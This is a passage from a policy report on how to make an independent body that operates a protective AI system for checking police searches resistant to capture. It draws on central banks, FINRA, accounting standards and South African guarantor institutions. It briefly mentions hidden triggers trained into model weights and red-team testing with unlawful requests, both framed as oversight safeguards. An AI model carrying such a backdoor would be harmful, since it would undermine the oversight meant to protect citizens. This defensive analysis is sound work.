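These remedies assume that a regulator can find competent people who don't depend on the industry. Bank regulators can train accountants and economists, and universities produce plenty of both. An operating body would find it much harder to hire people who understand the most advanced AI models, because most of those people work for a handful of developers. The top of the main US federal pay scale was about $195,000 in 2025, roughly a fifth of the $1 million that Thomas uses as a benchmark for a good AI engineer's pay. An operating body may well find industry pressure harder to resist than political pressure.

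| Remedy | Problem when nearly every engineer comes from the developers | Version that could still work |
|---|---|---|
| Cooling-off period | A broad ban excludes most possible employers | One year, on full pay, covering only the system's suppliers |
| Higher pay | Developers can raise their offers | Market pay for a small team |
| Rotation | All the reviewers may want the same next job | Two separate reviews of every update, either of which can stop it |
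| Own research staff | The body cannot train leading models | A team that only tests and attacks the finished system |
| Public advocate | Few advocates understand the technology | An advocate with a budget for hiring testers |
| Resident examiners | They may know and admire the people they watch | Short postings, with pay and promotion decided by the body |

The body could afford to extend the paid ban proposed earlier for board members to its engineers. If it has 60 engineers who stay for three years on average, 20 leave each year. Paying each of them $1 million during a one-year ban would add $20 million to a $60 million payroll. The levy on the $200 billion of computing sales assumed earlier would have to rise from 0.03 to 0.04 per cent.

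AI developers pay their staff partly in shares, so an engineer who leaves one to join the operating body may own a large stake in the company whose updates she will review. She should have to sell it before she starts. US law already lets federal officials postpone the tax on such forced sales, and the operating body's staff would need the same relief.

Adding reviewers helps less than it seems to if they all come from the same place. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of overlooking a flaw to please the supplier. If two reviewers decide separately and either can stop the update, there is a 9 per cent chance that both overlook the flaw. But if most reviewers hope to work for that supplier, and each has an 80 per cent chance of overlooking the flaw, the chance that both do so is 64 per cent. Replacing one of them with an outsider who has a 30 per cent chance cuts this to 24 per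 cent. This is a strong argument for recruiting some reviewers from computer security firms, universities or abroad, even if they know less about the model.

The example of the SEC lawyers suggests that the body could benefit from its engineers' career ambitions. AI developers hire people who are good at finding flaws, so the body could publish each serious flaw once it was fixed and name the engineer who found it. Engineers would then improve their job prospects most by finding flaws in the supplier's system. Quiet approvals would not help them, whereas approvals at the patent office seem to have pleased examiners' future employers.

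Some work will have to stay with the developer's engineers, as it did at Boeing, because nobody else knows how the model was built. The operating body should choose those engineers, pay them, and make it an offence to withhold a test result. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) similarly holds that an AI company should neither pay its outside assessors nor have authority over them, even if they work in its building. Several developers have recently given outside assessors access, on varying terms.

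Rosenbacke and colleagues also point out that governments regulate AI companies on which they themselves depend. For a system that checks police searches, this could combine political and industry pressure. A minister who can't influence the board could offer the developer a larger defence contract if the next update overlooks searches marked "national security". The developer would then do the persuading, so it would not appear in the register of contacts between the government and the body's staff. The developer should therefore have to disclose all its dealings with the ministries whose searches the system checks.

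In mine safety, politicians sometimes pushed complacent inspectors to act. They cannot be relied on to do that here, because the system restrains the government's own searches. The best substitute is a public advocate, whom the legal profession could appoint. The advocate would have the right to submit unlawful test requests before each update goes live and to ask a court to block the update if any request succeeds. Writing good test requests takes knowledge of warrants and police work, which retired judges and detectives have and AI developers mostly lack. To find a hidden trigger that someone has trained into the weights, however, the advocate would have to hire from the same small pool of engineers as everyone else.

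## Overrides and accountability

Rules that keep ministers and lobbyists from dictating a board's decisions also make its mistakes harder to correct. In April and July 2011 the ECB raised interest rates during a debt crisis, and the euro area fell back into recession. The bank reversed both increases by December, under a new president, but no government could have ordered it to.

An operating body could leave an error uncorrected for longer. Suppose an update makes the police search system reject every warrant from a newly created court. Detectives lose evidence in hundreds of cases, while the board, proud of its record of preventing unlawful searches, blames the detectives' paperwork. Someone outside the board needs a lawful way to correct the error.

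Economists who favour independence have also worried about too much of it. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, compared the German central bank, the Bundesbank, with the Federal Reserve. They estimated that the output lost for each percentage point of lower inflation ranged from 2.6 to 3.6 in three German recessions and from 1.8 to 3.0 in four American ones, even though the Bundesbank's reputation should have made its losses smaller. They concluded that central bankers who don't answer to elected representatives tend to become too conservative. Seven recessions are limited evidence, and their wider comparison of countries found no such trade-off.

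### Three lawful overrides

Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom each let the government overrule the central bank by a set procedure. Canada's procedure grew out of a 1961 dispute, when the government wanted easier money than the governor, James Coyne, would allow. The government had no lawful way to instruct him, so it introduced a bill declaring his job vacant. The Senate rejected the bill, but Coyne resigned anyway. His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the understanding that the government could direct the bank if they disagreed, but would then have to take responsibility for the policy. Parliament wrote this into law in 1967.

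The *Bank of Canada Act* requires the finance minister to consult the governor before issuing a directive. If they still disagree, the minister may issue one in writing, in specific terms and for a stated period. The *Bank of England Act 1998* sets a higher bar, since the Treasury must be satisfied that "extreme economic circumstances" require its order. The *Reserve Bank of New Zealand Act 2021* lets the government replace the bank's objective of stable prices or add other objectives, but the bank's committee still chooses the interest rate.

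| | Canada | New Zealand | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Finance minister, with cabinet approval | Governor-General, on the minister's advice | Treasury, after consulting the governor |
| What the override changes | Monetary policy | The bank's objective | Monetary policy |
| Publication | At once in the official gazette; before Parliament within 15 days | On the legislation website and in the gazette; presented to Parliament | Laid before Parliament |
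| Parliament's vote | None required | May cancel the order | Both Houses must approve within 28 days |
| Longest duration | Whatever period the directive states | 12 months, with repeated extensions | Three months |
| Known uses | None since 1967 | None since the 1989 Act | None since 1998 |

Under the voting rules, if Parliament does nothing, the order lapses in the United Kingdom but stays in force in New Zealand, where the government can keep extending it.

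In New Zealand, the minister can also direct the bank to buy or sell foreign currency, and can delay publishing the direction for as long as publication would hamper the bank's work. The bank can refuse a direction it considers inconsistent with its economic objective, and the minister can then insist only by getting a public order that changes the objective. The minister can therefore give a secret direction only if the bank accepts that it fits the objective.

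No government can override the ECB in this way. The EU treaties forbid it to take instructions from anyone, and changing its main objective would require every member state to ratify a treaty amendment. The ECB's designers drew on the Bundesbank, but the ECB is much harder to correct. Germany could change the Bundesbank by ordinary legislation if the chamber representing its regional governments agreed, and did so in 1957 and 1992. Judges can rule that the ECB has exceeded its powers, but setting a bad interest rate is usually within those powers.

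The three national overrides may have gone unused because the central banks never made a bad enough mistake, because governments feared the publicity, or because governors gave in privately. The Fraser Institute's *The Ebb and Flow of Bank of Canada Independence* finds that informal agreements and personal dealings have mattered greatly in Canada, so the third explanation is hard to rule out.

### Lohmann's model

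Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) explains how an override can work without anyone using it. A government appoints a conservative central banker of the kind Rogoff recommended, but keeps the right to overrule the banker if it accepts a fixed penalty. Both then observe the state of the economy. In ordinary years the penalty exceeds what the government would gain by overruling the banker. After a severe shock the gain would exceed the penalty, so the banker gives way just far enough to make overruling no longer worthwhile.

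The inflation model from the start of this report can illustrate this, with λ = 0.5 for the government and 0.1 for the banker. Let people expect inflation of 0.4 per cent, and let a shock cut output by s points. A policymaker with weight λ then prefers inflation of

π = λ(0.4 + 4 + s) / (1 + λ).

If the government prefers an inflation rate of π_G and the banker chooses π, the government gains 0.75(π_G − π)² by overruling the banker. Suppose it also loses 3 whenever it overrules. Since 0.75 × 2² = 3, the government will tolerate any inflation rate within two percentage points of its own preference.

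| Output lost to the shock | Banker's preferred inflation | Government's preferred inflation | Government's gain from overruling | Inflation the banker sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 1.47 | 0.85 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 2.47 | 2.41 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 0.95 | 3.47 | 4.77 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 1.22 | 4.47 | 7.91 | 2.47 |

The banker ignores the government's wishes until the shock reaches about 3.9 points. Beyond that, each further point of lost output adds a third of a point to inflation, compared with a tenth or less before. The government never pays the 3, because the banker always prefers a partial concession to losing control. (In the full model people would expect slightly more than 0.4 per cent, since they know about these concessions.)

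If the cost were below 0.85, the banker would make concessions even in calm years, but if it were enormous, the government's threat would never matter. Mihov and Sibert (2002), in *Credibility and Flexibility with Monetary Policy Committees*, object that no government can choose this cost, or a banker's preferences, so precisely. They also doubt that anyone can define "extreme economic circumstances" tightly enough to stop an opportunistic government from claiming them.

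The numbers support their second point. Suppose there is no shock, but before an election the government wants output to be 8 points above normal instead of 4. Its preferred inflation rises to 2.8 per cent and its gain from overruling to 4.32, so the banker gives way and doubles inflation to 0.8 per cent. A fixed cost of overruling therefore allows the government to change the banker's policy for electoral gain as well as in an emergency.

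Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter*, offers a partial answer by arguing that the political damage from an override depends on who is watching. Voters can punish a government severely, but they notice only simple events, such as a governor's dismissal. Unions, banks and economists can do less damage, but they can recognise a good excuse. The Bundesbank regularly missed its targets for money growth and kept its reputation by explaining why to this second group. If informed observers can see an override, the damage depends on whether they think it was justified.

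Mihov and Sibert would do without the override. In their model, two policymakers serve overlapping terms, and some candidates care about output while others always vote for zero inflation. A new member who cares about output has reason to vote for zero inflation at first, to seem tough, but stops doing so when a shock is large enough. The committee therefore responds to emergencies without government interference. This result depends on appointing a mixture of people whose views the public doesn't know in advance.

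### The democratic objection

An override used only in emergencies still leaves unelected people in charge the rest of the time. Voters angry about prices can remove a president but not the governors who set interest rates. The Slaughter majority made this concern about accountability a constitutional principle, reasoning that only officials whom the president can dismiss remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", as Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the opinion. Justice Gorsuch added that faith in neutral experts had soon begun to look "quaint", according to Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter*.

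Paul Tucker, who defends central bank independence, accepts much of this. He writes in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy* that legal checks are necessary but judges cannot cure a democratic deficit.

Katz and Miran (2024), both former Treasury officials, apply the objection to the Federal Reserve's record in *Reform the Federal Reserve’s Governance to Deliver Better Monetary Outcomes*. In 2020 the bank decided, without asking Congress, to aim for inflation above 2 per cent for a time. It then dismissed rising prices as "transitory" before the worst inflation in four decades. Two officials resigned over their personal trading, but nobody lost a job over the inflation. Katz and Miran argue that independence without consequences protects bad policy and encourages groupthink.

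They propose single eight-year terms for Fed governors, whom the president could dismiss at will. Former governors could not take executive-branch jobs for four years. This ban would have kept Miran, who served as a governor while on leave from a White House job, from returning to that job. To balance the president's new power, all twelve reserve bank presidents would vote at every meeting, giving them a 12–7 majority over the Fed governors. State governors would choose the boards that appoint the reserve bank presidents.

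This plan is more careful than simply giving the president control of interest rates. Katz and Miran expected that the Supreme Court might soon let presidents dismiss the whole board, in which case twelve outside votes would be a useful buffer. Trump v. Cook has since weakened that argument. The buffer is also incomplete, because the president could dismiss the reserve bank presidents at will, and the governors would still have to approve their successors.

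Even if he left the reserve bank presidents alone, a US president with seven loyal governors would need only three of their twelve votes. If each of them had a 20 per cent chance of giving in, he would succeed 44 per cent of the time. Under the present rules, a US president with four loyal governors needs three of the other eight votes. If each of those voters were equally likely to give in, he would succeed 20 per cent of the time. Katz and Miran concede that markets might expect easier money and push up long-term interest rates, so they would apply at-will removal only to each seat's next occupant.

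The best reply to the objection is that letting a president dismiss officials is a crude way to make them answer to voters. A voter has one vote for a president who controls hundreds of agencies, and can hardly use it to judge a single interest-rate decision. As the commitment problem suggests, voters may also want to bind future governments, and their elected representatives can do that by statute. In *Central Banking and the Rule of Law*, Tucker stresses that the legislature can rewrite or withdraw a central bank's mandate. The American Interest's *Unelected Power* (2018), a review of his book, adds that politicians who think an agency is failing should have to object publicly and explicitly. These replies hold only if the legislature has made the important choices itself.

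### Tucker's tests

In a presentation of the argument of his book *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2023) sets three conditions for giving a power to an independent agency. The public must broadly agree on the purpose. Delegation must help to solve a commitment problem. And the agency must not have to make big choices about who gains and loses, or about society's basic values, which is why he would leave taxes and social security to politicians. If a task meets these conditions, he thinks the legislature should hold a public debate before it sets the objective.

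Three possible tasks for a protective AI system fare differently.

| Task | Settled purpose | Commitment problem | Free of big value choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that a court has issued a warrant covering the search | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge whether a search is worth the intrusion | Partly | Yes | No |
| Block unlawful military orders | For obvious crimes | Yes | Only for obvious crimes |

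The police search system is acceptable as long as it only checks whether police have a warrant. The legislature has already decided that police need warrants, and the court's register shows whether one exists. But engineers have no better claim than anyone else to decide how much privacy to give up for safety. If the public wants a "national security" exemption, the legislature should debate it and write it into the law.

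The line is harder to maintain in practice. Suppose police request location data from a carmaker, and the law mentions only phone companies. The system has to respond somehow, and whatever its training leads it to do becomes national policy the same day, whereas a stubborn judge affects only the cases in one courtroom. The operating body should therefore send such questions to a court and publish the answer. Until the court rules, the system should refer similar requests to a judge.

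Katz and Miran share many of Tucker's concerns but doubt that politicians will agree on narrow mandates soon. This doubt is serious for central banks, whose work has spread into bank regulation and emergency lending. A legislature creating a protective AI system can start with a narrow mandate, though it will face the same temptation to expand that mandate.

### Carry-over to an operating body

Lohmann's model, like Barro and Gordon's, assumes a well-meaning government. But a minister may gain most from overriding a search system when he wants to read a rival's messages. Making overrides more politically damaging would then deter honest governments before desperate ones, so someone who gains nothing from the search has to examine the reason for the override.

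Quiet concessions like the banker's would also be dangerous here. A board that expected the government to overrule it might approve a small exemption to avoid a fight, and the public would never learn of the exemption. The statute should forbid the board from granting any exemptions. A minister whose request was refused would then have to proceed in public, as with New Zealand's currency directions.

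The choice of override design matters more for this system than for a central bank, because the authority holding the override may be the one whose searches the system checks.

| Design | What it prevents | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate publication | Secret exemptions | The government doesn't fear publicity |
| A 30-day delay | Hasty changes after an attack | A real emergency can't wait |
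| Consent of a court as well as the government | The executive acting alone | The government has captured the court |
| A two-thirds vote in the legislature | A narrow majority acting alone | One party holds two-thirds, or a minority blocks a needed correction |
| Power to pause the system, not rewrite it | Turning the system against opponents | Judges can't handle the extra work |

No single design in the table is enough. A supermajority requirement may not restrain a government that holds a supermajority, as Orbán's and then Magyar's did in Hungary. Requiring a court's consent is safer in most countries, because judges have their own reasons to defend the warrant system.

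Most emergencies can be handled with an exception for a single case, without overriding the whole system. If the system wrongly refuses a search for a kidnapped child, a duty judge should be able to approve that one search within minutes and record why, leaving the rules unchanged for everybody else. With such exceptions available, a 30-day delay for broader changes does much less harm.

If the system itself is malfunctioning, the government should be able to ask a panel of judges to pause it. The pause would begin once the panel agreed, and the government would have to publish the order the same day. It would end after 14 days unless both the panel and the legislature renewed it, and pauses could total no more than perhaps 60 days in any year. Without the yearly limit, a government could impose one short pause after another, much as New Zealand's law allows repeated extensions.

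During the pause, judges would check every request by hand, as they would in any other outage, but there could be too many for them to handle. If police make 3,000 requests a day and 50 judges are available, each judge gets 60, or eight minutes per request in an eight-hour day. Tired judges would start approving everything, and a government might seek a pause for that reason. The statute should cap searches during a pause at the number judges can examine properly, so that police can make fewer searches than before.

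A permanent change to the rules should require an ordinary statute, which the operating body would then carry out through its usual tests and votes. This keeps the legislature in charge of the law, as Tucker's argument requires, while denying ministers direct access to the weights or instructions. The legislature could therefore abolish warrants, unless the constitution forbids it.

The body would need regular scrutiny even when nobody sought an override. Debelle and Fischer worried about overly conservative central bankers. The same worry applies to a board that hears only about the unlawful searches it allows, because its safest course is to refuse too many requests. Auditors should therefore publish two error rates, one for unlawful requests that the system approved and one for lawful requests that it refused. The legislature could set a ceiling for each rate and question the board in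 public when either ceiling was exceeded.

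## Which legal form could an operating body take?

Most current proposals for new AI institutions would create bodies that regulate AI developers by writing safety rules or testing models before release. None of these bodies would run a protective AI system, but their designers face the same problem as anyone planning an operating body. Since Trump v. Slaughter, the US president can dismiss the leaders of almost any federal agency at will, so an independent AI institution needs either an unusual legal form or some substitute for removal protection.

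Cass Sunstein, Mark Thomas and Stavros Gadinis have each proposed a different form. Constitutional scholars have described another, which South Africa and other countries use to protect elections and investigate corruption.

| Form | Who appoints members | Who can dismiss them | Who pays | Who can veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statutory commission (Sunstein) | The president, with the Senate's consent | The president, at will | Congress, or perhaps AI companies | Courts, over its rules and penalties |
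| Supervised self-regulatory organisation (Thomas) | Industry and independent board members together | Only the board | A levy on computing power | A government supervisor, over appointments, rules and budget |
| Private standards board (Gadinis) | Trustees of a foundation | The trustees | The foundation | Public regulators, over appointments only |
| Constitutional body (South Africa's Public Protector) | The president, after 60 per cent of the National Assembly approves | Two-thirds of the Assembly, for stated causes | Parliament, each year | Courts, over its findings |

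### A statutory commission

*The AI Regulatory Commission* (Sunstein, 2026) calls for a federal agency with a chair and four other members. The agency could investigate AI companies, make rules, impose fines and issue emergency orders against catastrophic threats. Sunstein, a legal scholar who once ran the White House office that reviews regulations, leaves open whether the agency should license models and whether it should charge the companies for its work.

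Sunstein sees a good argument for making the commission independent but doubts that Congress still has the power to do so. He therefore suggests that the president might publicly agree to dismiss members only for cause. No court could enforce the promise, but he thinks it could still be important.

A president's promise not to dismiss the operators would only make dismissing them more embarrassing. Unwritten conventions had the same weakness, and they failed to stop Trump's dismissals in 2025. A later president who dismissed the operators would not be breaking their own word.

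The president could make the promise somewhat firmer by issuing it as a regulation. During the Watergate scandal, the attorney general used a regulation to limit the grounds for dismissing the special prosecutor. In United States v. Nixon (1974), the Supreme Court held that this regulation bound the executive branch while it remained in force. A president with a similar regulation would have to revoke it openly before dismissing a commissioner. Revoking it might take only a day, and after Slaughter a court might not enforce the regulation at all, but legislators and journalists would at least have a warning.

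Congress could lawfully have such a commission run the police search system, but the president could then replace its members with people who would approve a "national security" exemption. The commission's lawyers might point out that the Slaughter majority wrote about agencies that act "against private parties", whereas this one would act against the police. The government would reply that supervising federal agents is an even more executive task than fining a company, and would probably win.

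The exception in Trump v. Cook, which rests on the history of the early national banks, is unlikely to help an operating body. Judges checked searches in the founding era, so the same kind of historical argument would support giving the system to the courts.

### A supervised self-regulatory organisation

A self-regulatory organisation is a private, industry-funded body that makes and enforces binding rules under a government agency's supervision. The usual model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates US stockbrokers under the SEC. Most leading AI developers already belong to a voluntary group, the Frontier Model Forum. According to Lawfare, it lacks the statutory authority, compulsory membership and government oversight that would make it a supervised regulator.

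FINRA's *Election Notice* (2026) describes a board with ten seats for the brokerage industry, one for the chief executive and the rest for members of the public. Small firms elect three governors, mid-size firms one and large firms three. In April 2026 FINRA had 2,847 small firms and 156 large ones, so a large firm's vote carried about 18 times the weight of a small firm's. The board appoints the three remaining industry governors and all the public ones. Governors serve three-year terms and can generally serve no more than two in a row. Federal law lets the SEC remove a governor, but only after a hearing and for serious failings such as wilful abuse of authority.

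The *FINRA Governance Review* by PIABA, a group of lawyers who represent investors, traces the public majority to a scandal at the Nasdaq stock market. In 1994 two economists, William Christie and Paul Schultz, reported that Nasdaq dealers avoided quoting many share prices in odd eighths of a dollar. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more. In 1996 the SEC found that FINRA's predecessor had failed to oversee the market properly and that dealers had undue influence over its regulatory work. The SEC required the organisation to give outsiders substantial representation.

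In November 2026 FINRA asked the SEC to let industry governors outnumber public ones again, by one or two seats on a board of 13 to 20. Public governors would hold between 41.7 and 47.4 per cent of the seats, excluding the chief executive's, according to Bureaucracy Times' *FINRA Seeks to Reverse Public-Majority Governance Rules* (2026). A two-seat lead would give the industry an outright majority, such as seven seats of 13, while a one-seat lead would give it exactly half, such as ten of 20, so that it would need only the chief executive's vote for a majority. FINRA argues that the old conflict of interest ended when its predecessor sold Nasdaq in 2006, and that its audit committee would keep a public majority. The comment period ended on 4 December, according to the SEC's *Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) Rulemaking* page.

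Thomas relies on an independent majority of two or three seats for his AI regulator. FINRA's request is a good reason to write that majority into the statute, so that the organisation and its supervisor cannot remove it by changing the by-laws. He would give members staggered terms of more than four years and allow only the board to dismiss a member. He considers the board beyond the president's removal power because it would be private.

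A candidate for an independent seat in Thomas's design would need the votes of a majority of the industry members and a majority of the sitting independent members. This keeps out people whom developers would refuse to work with, but it also lets the industry block its own overseers. On a board with ten industry members, any five could block a candidate who seemed too strict. The supervisor could also veto candidates, so a hostile president could keep independent seats empty.

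The supervisor can only veto, which probably helps the legal case. In Free Enterprise Fund, the Supreme Court distinguished an audit regulator from private self-regulatory organisations because the government had created it and appointed its members. Thomas would have either the statute or a selection committee name the first independent members. If Congress names them in the statute, opponents could argue that they are government officers.

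Google and the US Treasury have also taken up the FINRA model:

- Google's version would have developers submit models for testing up to 30 days before release. Participation would start as voluntary and later become a condition of selling in the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*.
- Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, proposed a board of independent technical experts in July 2026. The industry would fund it, and it would develop tests with government agencies and national laboratories.
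- The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a plan for a regulator reporting to the SEC. A Bloomberg report carried in Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026) said that the White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July. Trump had not yet seen it, and its funding was unclear.

The administration was still considering such a body in early September, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026). Later that month Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT".

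Critics object that such a regulator would serve its members. Wilkins (2026), in *Fear Itself*, accuses AI companies of using public alarm to ask for more room to regulate themselves. She heads the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and wants public oversight that includes workers and civil society. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, written for the same institute, accepts self-regulation as part of a wider system but warns against rules that lock in the advantages of a few large companies. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares industry funding to bond issuers paying the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 crisis. It would let industry fund shared testing tools but not the writing of standards.

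Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, considers the argument for delegating to private experts serious but incomplete. He grants that the government lacks knowledge and moves slowly, but says audited self-regulation has a history of "recurring failure modes and constitutional barriers" (abstract of his paper, posted in Legal Theory Blog, *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny*, 2026).

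One barrier is the private nondelegation doctrine, which stops Congress from giving a private group binding power over others unless a government agency supervises it. Thomas explains that the agency must approve the group's rules before they take effect, and that some courts have suggested the agency must also be able to edit them. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a brokerage firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision.

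Thomas can accept this requirement because his regulator would restrain AI companies, but it nearly rules out using a private body to restrain the executive. The law would require a supervising agency that could overrule the private board, and the president would control that agency. If the board refused to exempt "national security" searches, the president could tell the supervisor to reverse the decision. Cook's exception would not protect the supervisor, because its work would have nothing to do with money.

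Supervisors also tend to gain power over time. Congress expanded the SEC's authority over self-regulatory organisations in 1975, after gaps in their performance, according to a Cato Institute article. In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of trades in US shares and options that 29 exchanges and associations are responsible for. Congress, rather than the industry, would then fund it through appropriations, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). A supervisor that took over the police search system in this way would acquire the system's weights and its record of every search the police had requested.

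### A private standards board

Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, thinks a federal AI agency cannot be independent after Slaughter. AI companies already publish safety policies, but he points out that no independent party checks whether they follow them. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, he proposes a private board to write a standard and a corps of auditors to verify that companies meet it.

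His model is international accounting. In 1973 professional bodies of accountants set up a committee in London to write common standards. The SEC later refused to recognise these standards unless the committee became more independent. In 2001 a board of full-time members replaced the committee. They gave up their ties to firms and drew their salaries from a foundation. In 2009 a group of public authorities, including the SEC and the European Commission, gained a veto over the appointment of the foundation's trustees, who choose the board. More than 140 jurisdictions now require the board's standards, though the United States has its own.

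This arrangement gives governments less control than Thomas's does. They can reject a trustee but cannot rewrite a standard or cut the budget. However, a standard has force only where governments adopt it, and they can threaten to stop. Politicians have used threats to get accounting rules changed without needing to dismiss anyone. In October 2008, as bank shares collapsed, European leaders wanted banks to be able to avoid reporting some losses at market prices. The European Commission was ready to write its own exception, so the board changed the rule within days, without its usual public consultation. The following spring, the American accounting board loosened its rules three weeks after members of Congress threatened to do it themselves.

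A private board could help to check a protective AI system by writing unlawful requests that the police search system must refuse, testing the system on them and publishing the results. That would be lawful in the United States without relying on Cook, because the board would only report on the government and not command it. To run the system and stop actual searches, the board would need a statute that made its refusals binding. It would then face the same nondelegation problem as Thomas's regulator.

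The veto would also need different holders than in accounting, where the public authorities mostly want honest company reports. The interior ministries of several countries might all prefer lax rules on searches, so senior judges from several countries would be a safer choice.

### Guarantor institutions

Some constitutions create bodies specifically to restrain the people in power. The legal scholar Tarunabh Khaitan calls them guarantor institutions. In a 2021 article, he defines one as a constitutional institution designed to give a credible and lasting guarantee to a particular norm that does not enforce itself. Fair elections need such a guarantee because politicians have both the means and a motive to undermine them. A guarantor therefore needs expertise in its subject, independence from those politicians, and accountability for its own conduct.

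Mark Tushnet, a constitutional scholar at Harvard, explains in *The New Fourth Branch* (2021) why the legislature, executive and courts may not be enough. James Madison expected the legislature and the executive to check each other, but when one party controls both, its members have little reason to investigate their own leaders. Courts can help, but they act only when someone brings a case, and they are poorly equipped to run an election or trace money through hundreds of accounts.

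This theory suits a protective AI system better than the theory of central banks does, because Khaitan and Tushnet assume that the government may want to cheat. However, there is less evidence for it, and that evidence consists largely of case studies.

Chapter Nine of South Africa's 1996 constitution creates six institutions to support democracy, bars anyone from interfering with them and requires other state bodies to protect them. One is the Public Protector, who investigates misconduct in government and serves a single seven-year term. A committee drawn from all parties in the National Assembly nominates a candidate, whom 60 per cent of the Assembly must approve. The Assembly can dismiss the Public Protector only by a two-thirds vote, after a committee has found misconduct, incapacity or incompetence.

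Appointing a Public Protector takes 240 of the Assembly's 400 votes, and dismissing one takes 267. After the 2009 election the African National Congress (ANC) held 264 seats, so it could appoint a Public Protector alone but was three votes short of dismissing one. In 2014 the Public Protector, Thuli Madonsela, found that President Jacob Zuma had improperly benefited from state-funded work on his private home, and told him to repay part of the cost. The Assembly, where his party, the ANC, had a majority, accepted a minister's report that he owed nothing. In March 2016 the Constitutional Court ruled that the Public Protector's orders bind the government unless a court sets them aside. Zuma repaid 7.8 million rand, about half a million dollars.

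Her successor, Busisiwe Mkhwebane, showed what can go wrong. In 2017 she ordered parliament to begin amending the constitution to remove the central bank's duty to protect the value of the currency. A court set the order aside within two months. President Cyril Ramaphosa suspended her in June 2022, two days after her office had sent him questions about a theft at his farm. A lower court ruled the suspension unlawful because of its timing, but the Constitutional Court overturned that ruling. The Assembly dismissed her in September 2023 by 318 votes to 43, about a month before her term would have ended. The ANC held only 230 seats, so the dismissal needed support from other parties.

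Strong protection against dismissal kept an unsuitable official in office for most of her term, but judges could quickly cancel her worst order. An operating body's board members need the same protection, and courts should be able to reverse a single decision within days, even if dismissing a member takes much longer.

South Africa's Electoral Commission is an even closer match because it runs elections, which the government has a motive to manipulate. It keeps the voters' roll and counts the ballots. A panel led by the country's most senior judge shortlists candidates for the commission. In the 2024 election, the governing ANC lost its majority for the first time since the end of apartheid and accepted the result.

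The commission has made serious mistakes too. In 2015 the Constitutional Court set aside several local elections, partly because the commission had registered people in districts where they did not live. In 2013 the Public Protector criticised the lease of the commission's headquarters, and the commission's chair resigned the next year after a special court recommended her removal. Outsiders could correct the commission because the constitution had not put all the guarantors under a single leader.

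A treaty can put a body further out of a single government's reach, as the EU treaties do for the European Central Bank, but much depends on the treaty's exit terms. In 2006 Guatemala agreed with the United Nations to create an international commission that would help its prosecutors investigate corruption and organised crime. The commission's mandate lasted only two years at a time, so it depended on the consent of presidents it might have to investigate. Its work led to the resignation and arrest of President Otto Pérez Molina in 2015. His successor, Jimmy Morales, who also came under investigation, barred the commission's head from the country and refused to renew the mandate, which ended in 2019.

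In a country whose constitution allows it, a guarantor institution could lawfully run the police search system and refuse the executive's requests, because its purpose is to restrain the executive. In the United States, such an institution would probably need a constitutional amendment, which requires a two-thirds vote in both houses of Congress and ratification by 38 states. An amendment would make Cook's exception unnecessary. A treaty could not replace the amendment, because the Supreme Court held in 1957 that international agreements cannot override the Constitution.

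### Carry-over to an operating body

A constitutional guarantor is the best form for an operating body where a legislature can create one. It should have a permanent mandate, and amending its protections should require votes from more than one party. Constitutional status doesn't provide money or engineers, and the Chapter Nine bodies still depend on parliament for their yearly budgets, so the same package would have to include funding and hiring rules. A private standards board could test the system from outside.

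In the United States, the judicial branch is the most promising place for a federal operating body. Federal magistrate judges, who handle many search warrants, serve eight-year terms. District judges appoint them and can remove them only for incompetence, misconduct, neglect of duty or disability. Checking whether a warrant exists and covers a search resembles work that magistrates and court clerks already do. In Mistretta v. United States (1989), the Supreme Court also allowed Congress to place an agency that writes sentencing guidelines in the judicial branch. The precedent is helpful but not decisive, because that agency does not block the actions of federal officers.

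Putting the operating body in the courts would limit what its system could do. Judges have long approved searches but have no established role in directing soldiers, so a system that blocked unlawful military orders would fit badly there. Courts also have little experience of defending valuable software, and in August 2025 the federal judiciary disclosed sophisticated attacks on its electronic case files. Because the body would both help judges and answer to them, they could come to rely on it instead of reading warrants themselves. To guard against this, judges should regularly review a random sample of the searches the system approves.

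States have more freedom because the Slaughter ruling concerns only the federal president. State and local governments also employ most American police officers. A state could create an operating body by statute or in its own constitution and protect its members from the governor. California divides appointments to its privacy regulator's five-member board among the governor, the attorney general and the two houses of the legislature. But whoever appoints a member can also dismiss that member at will, so an operating body built on this model would need a rule allowing dismissal only for cause.

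A state body could not control searches by the FBI or other federal agencies. Local police who wanted to avoid the system might therefore ask federal agents to run a search for them and share the results. The state could discourage this by forbidding its police to request such searches and its prosecutors to use the results.

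## How AI companies' own safeguards have held up

Private companies run and update all of today's most advanced AI systems, so their record is the closest evidence of how the operator of a protective AI system might hold up under pressure. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given a separate body legal power over their directors. Employees, investors and the US government have since shown that they can have considerable influence over these companies without that power.

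### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its six board members had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. On 17 November four of them dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, stating that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They had full legal power to do so. Five days later Altman had his job back, and three of the four had agreed to leave the board.

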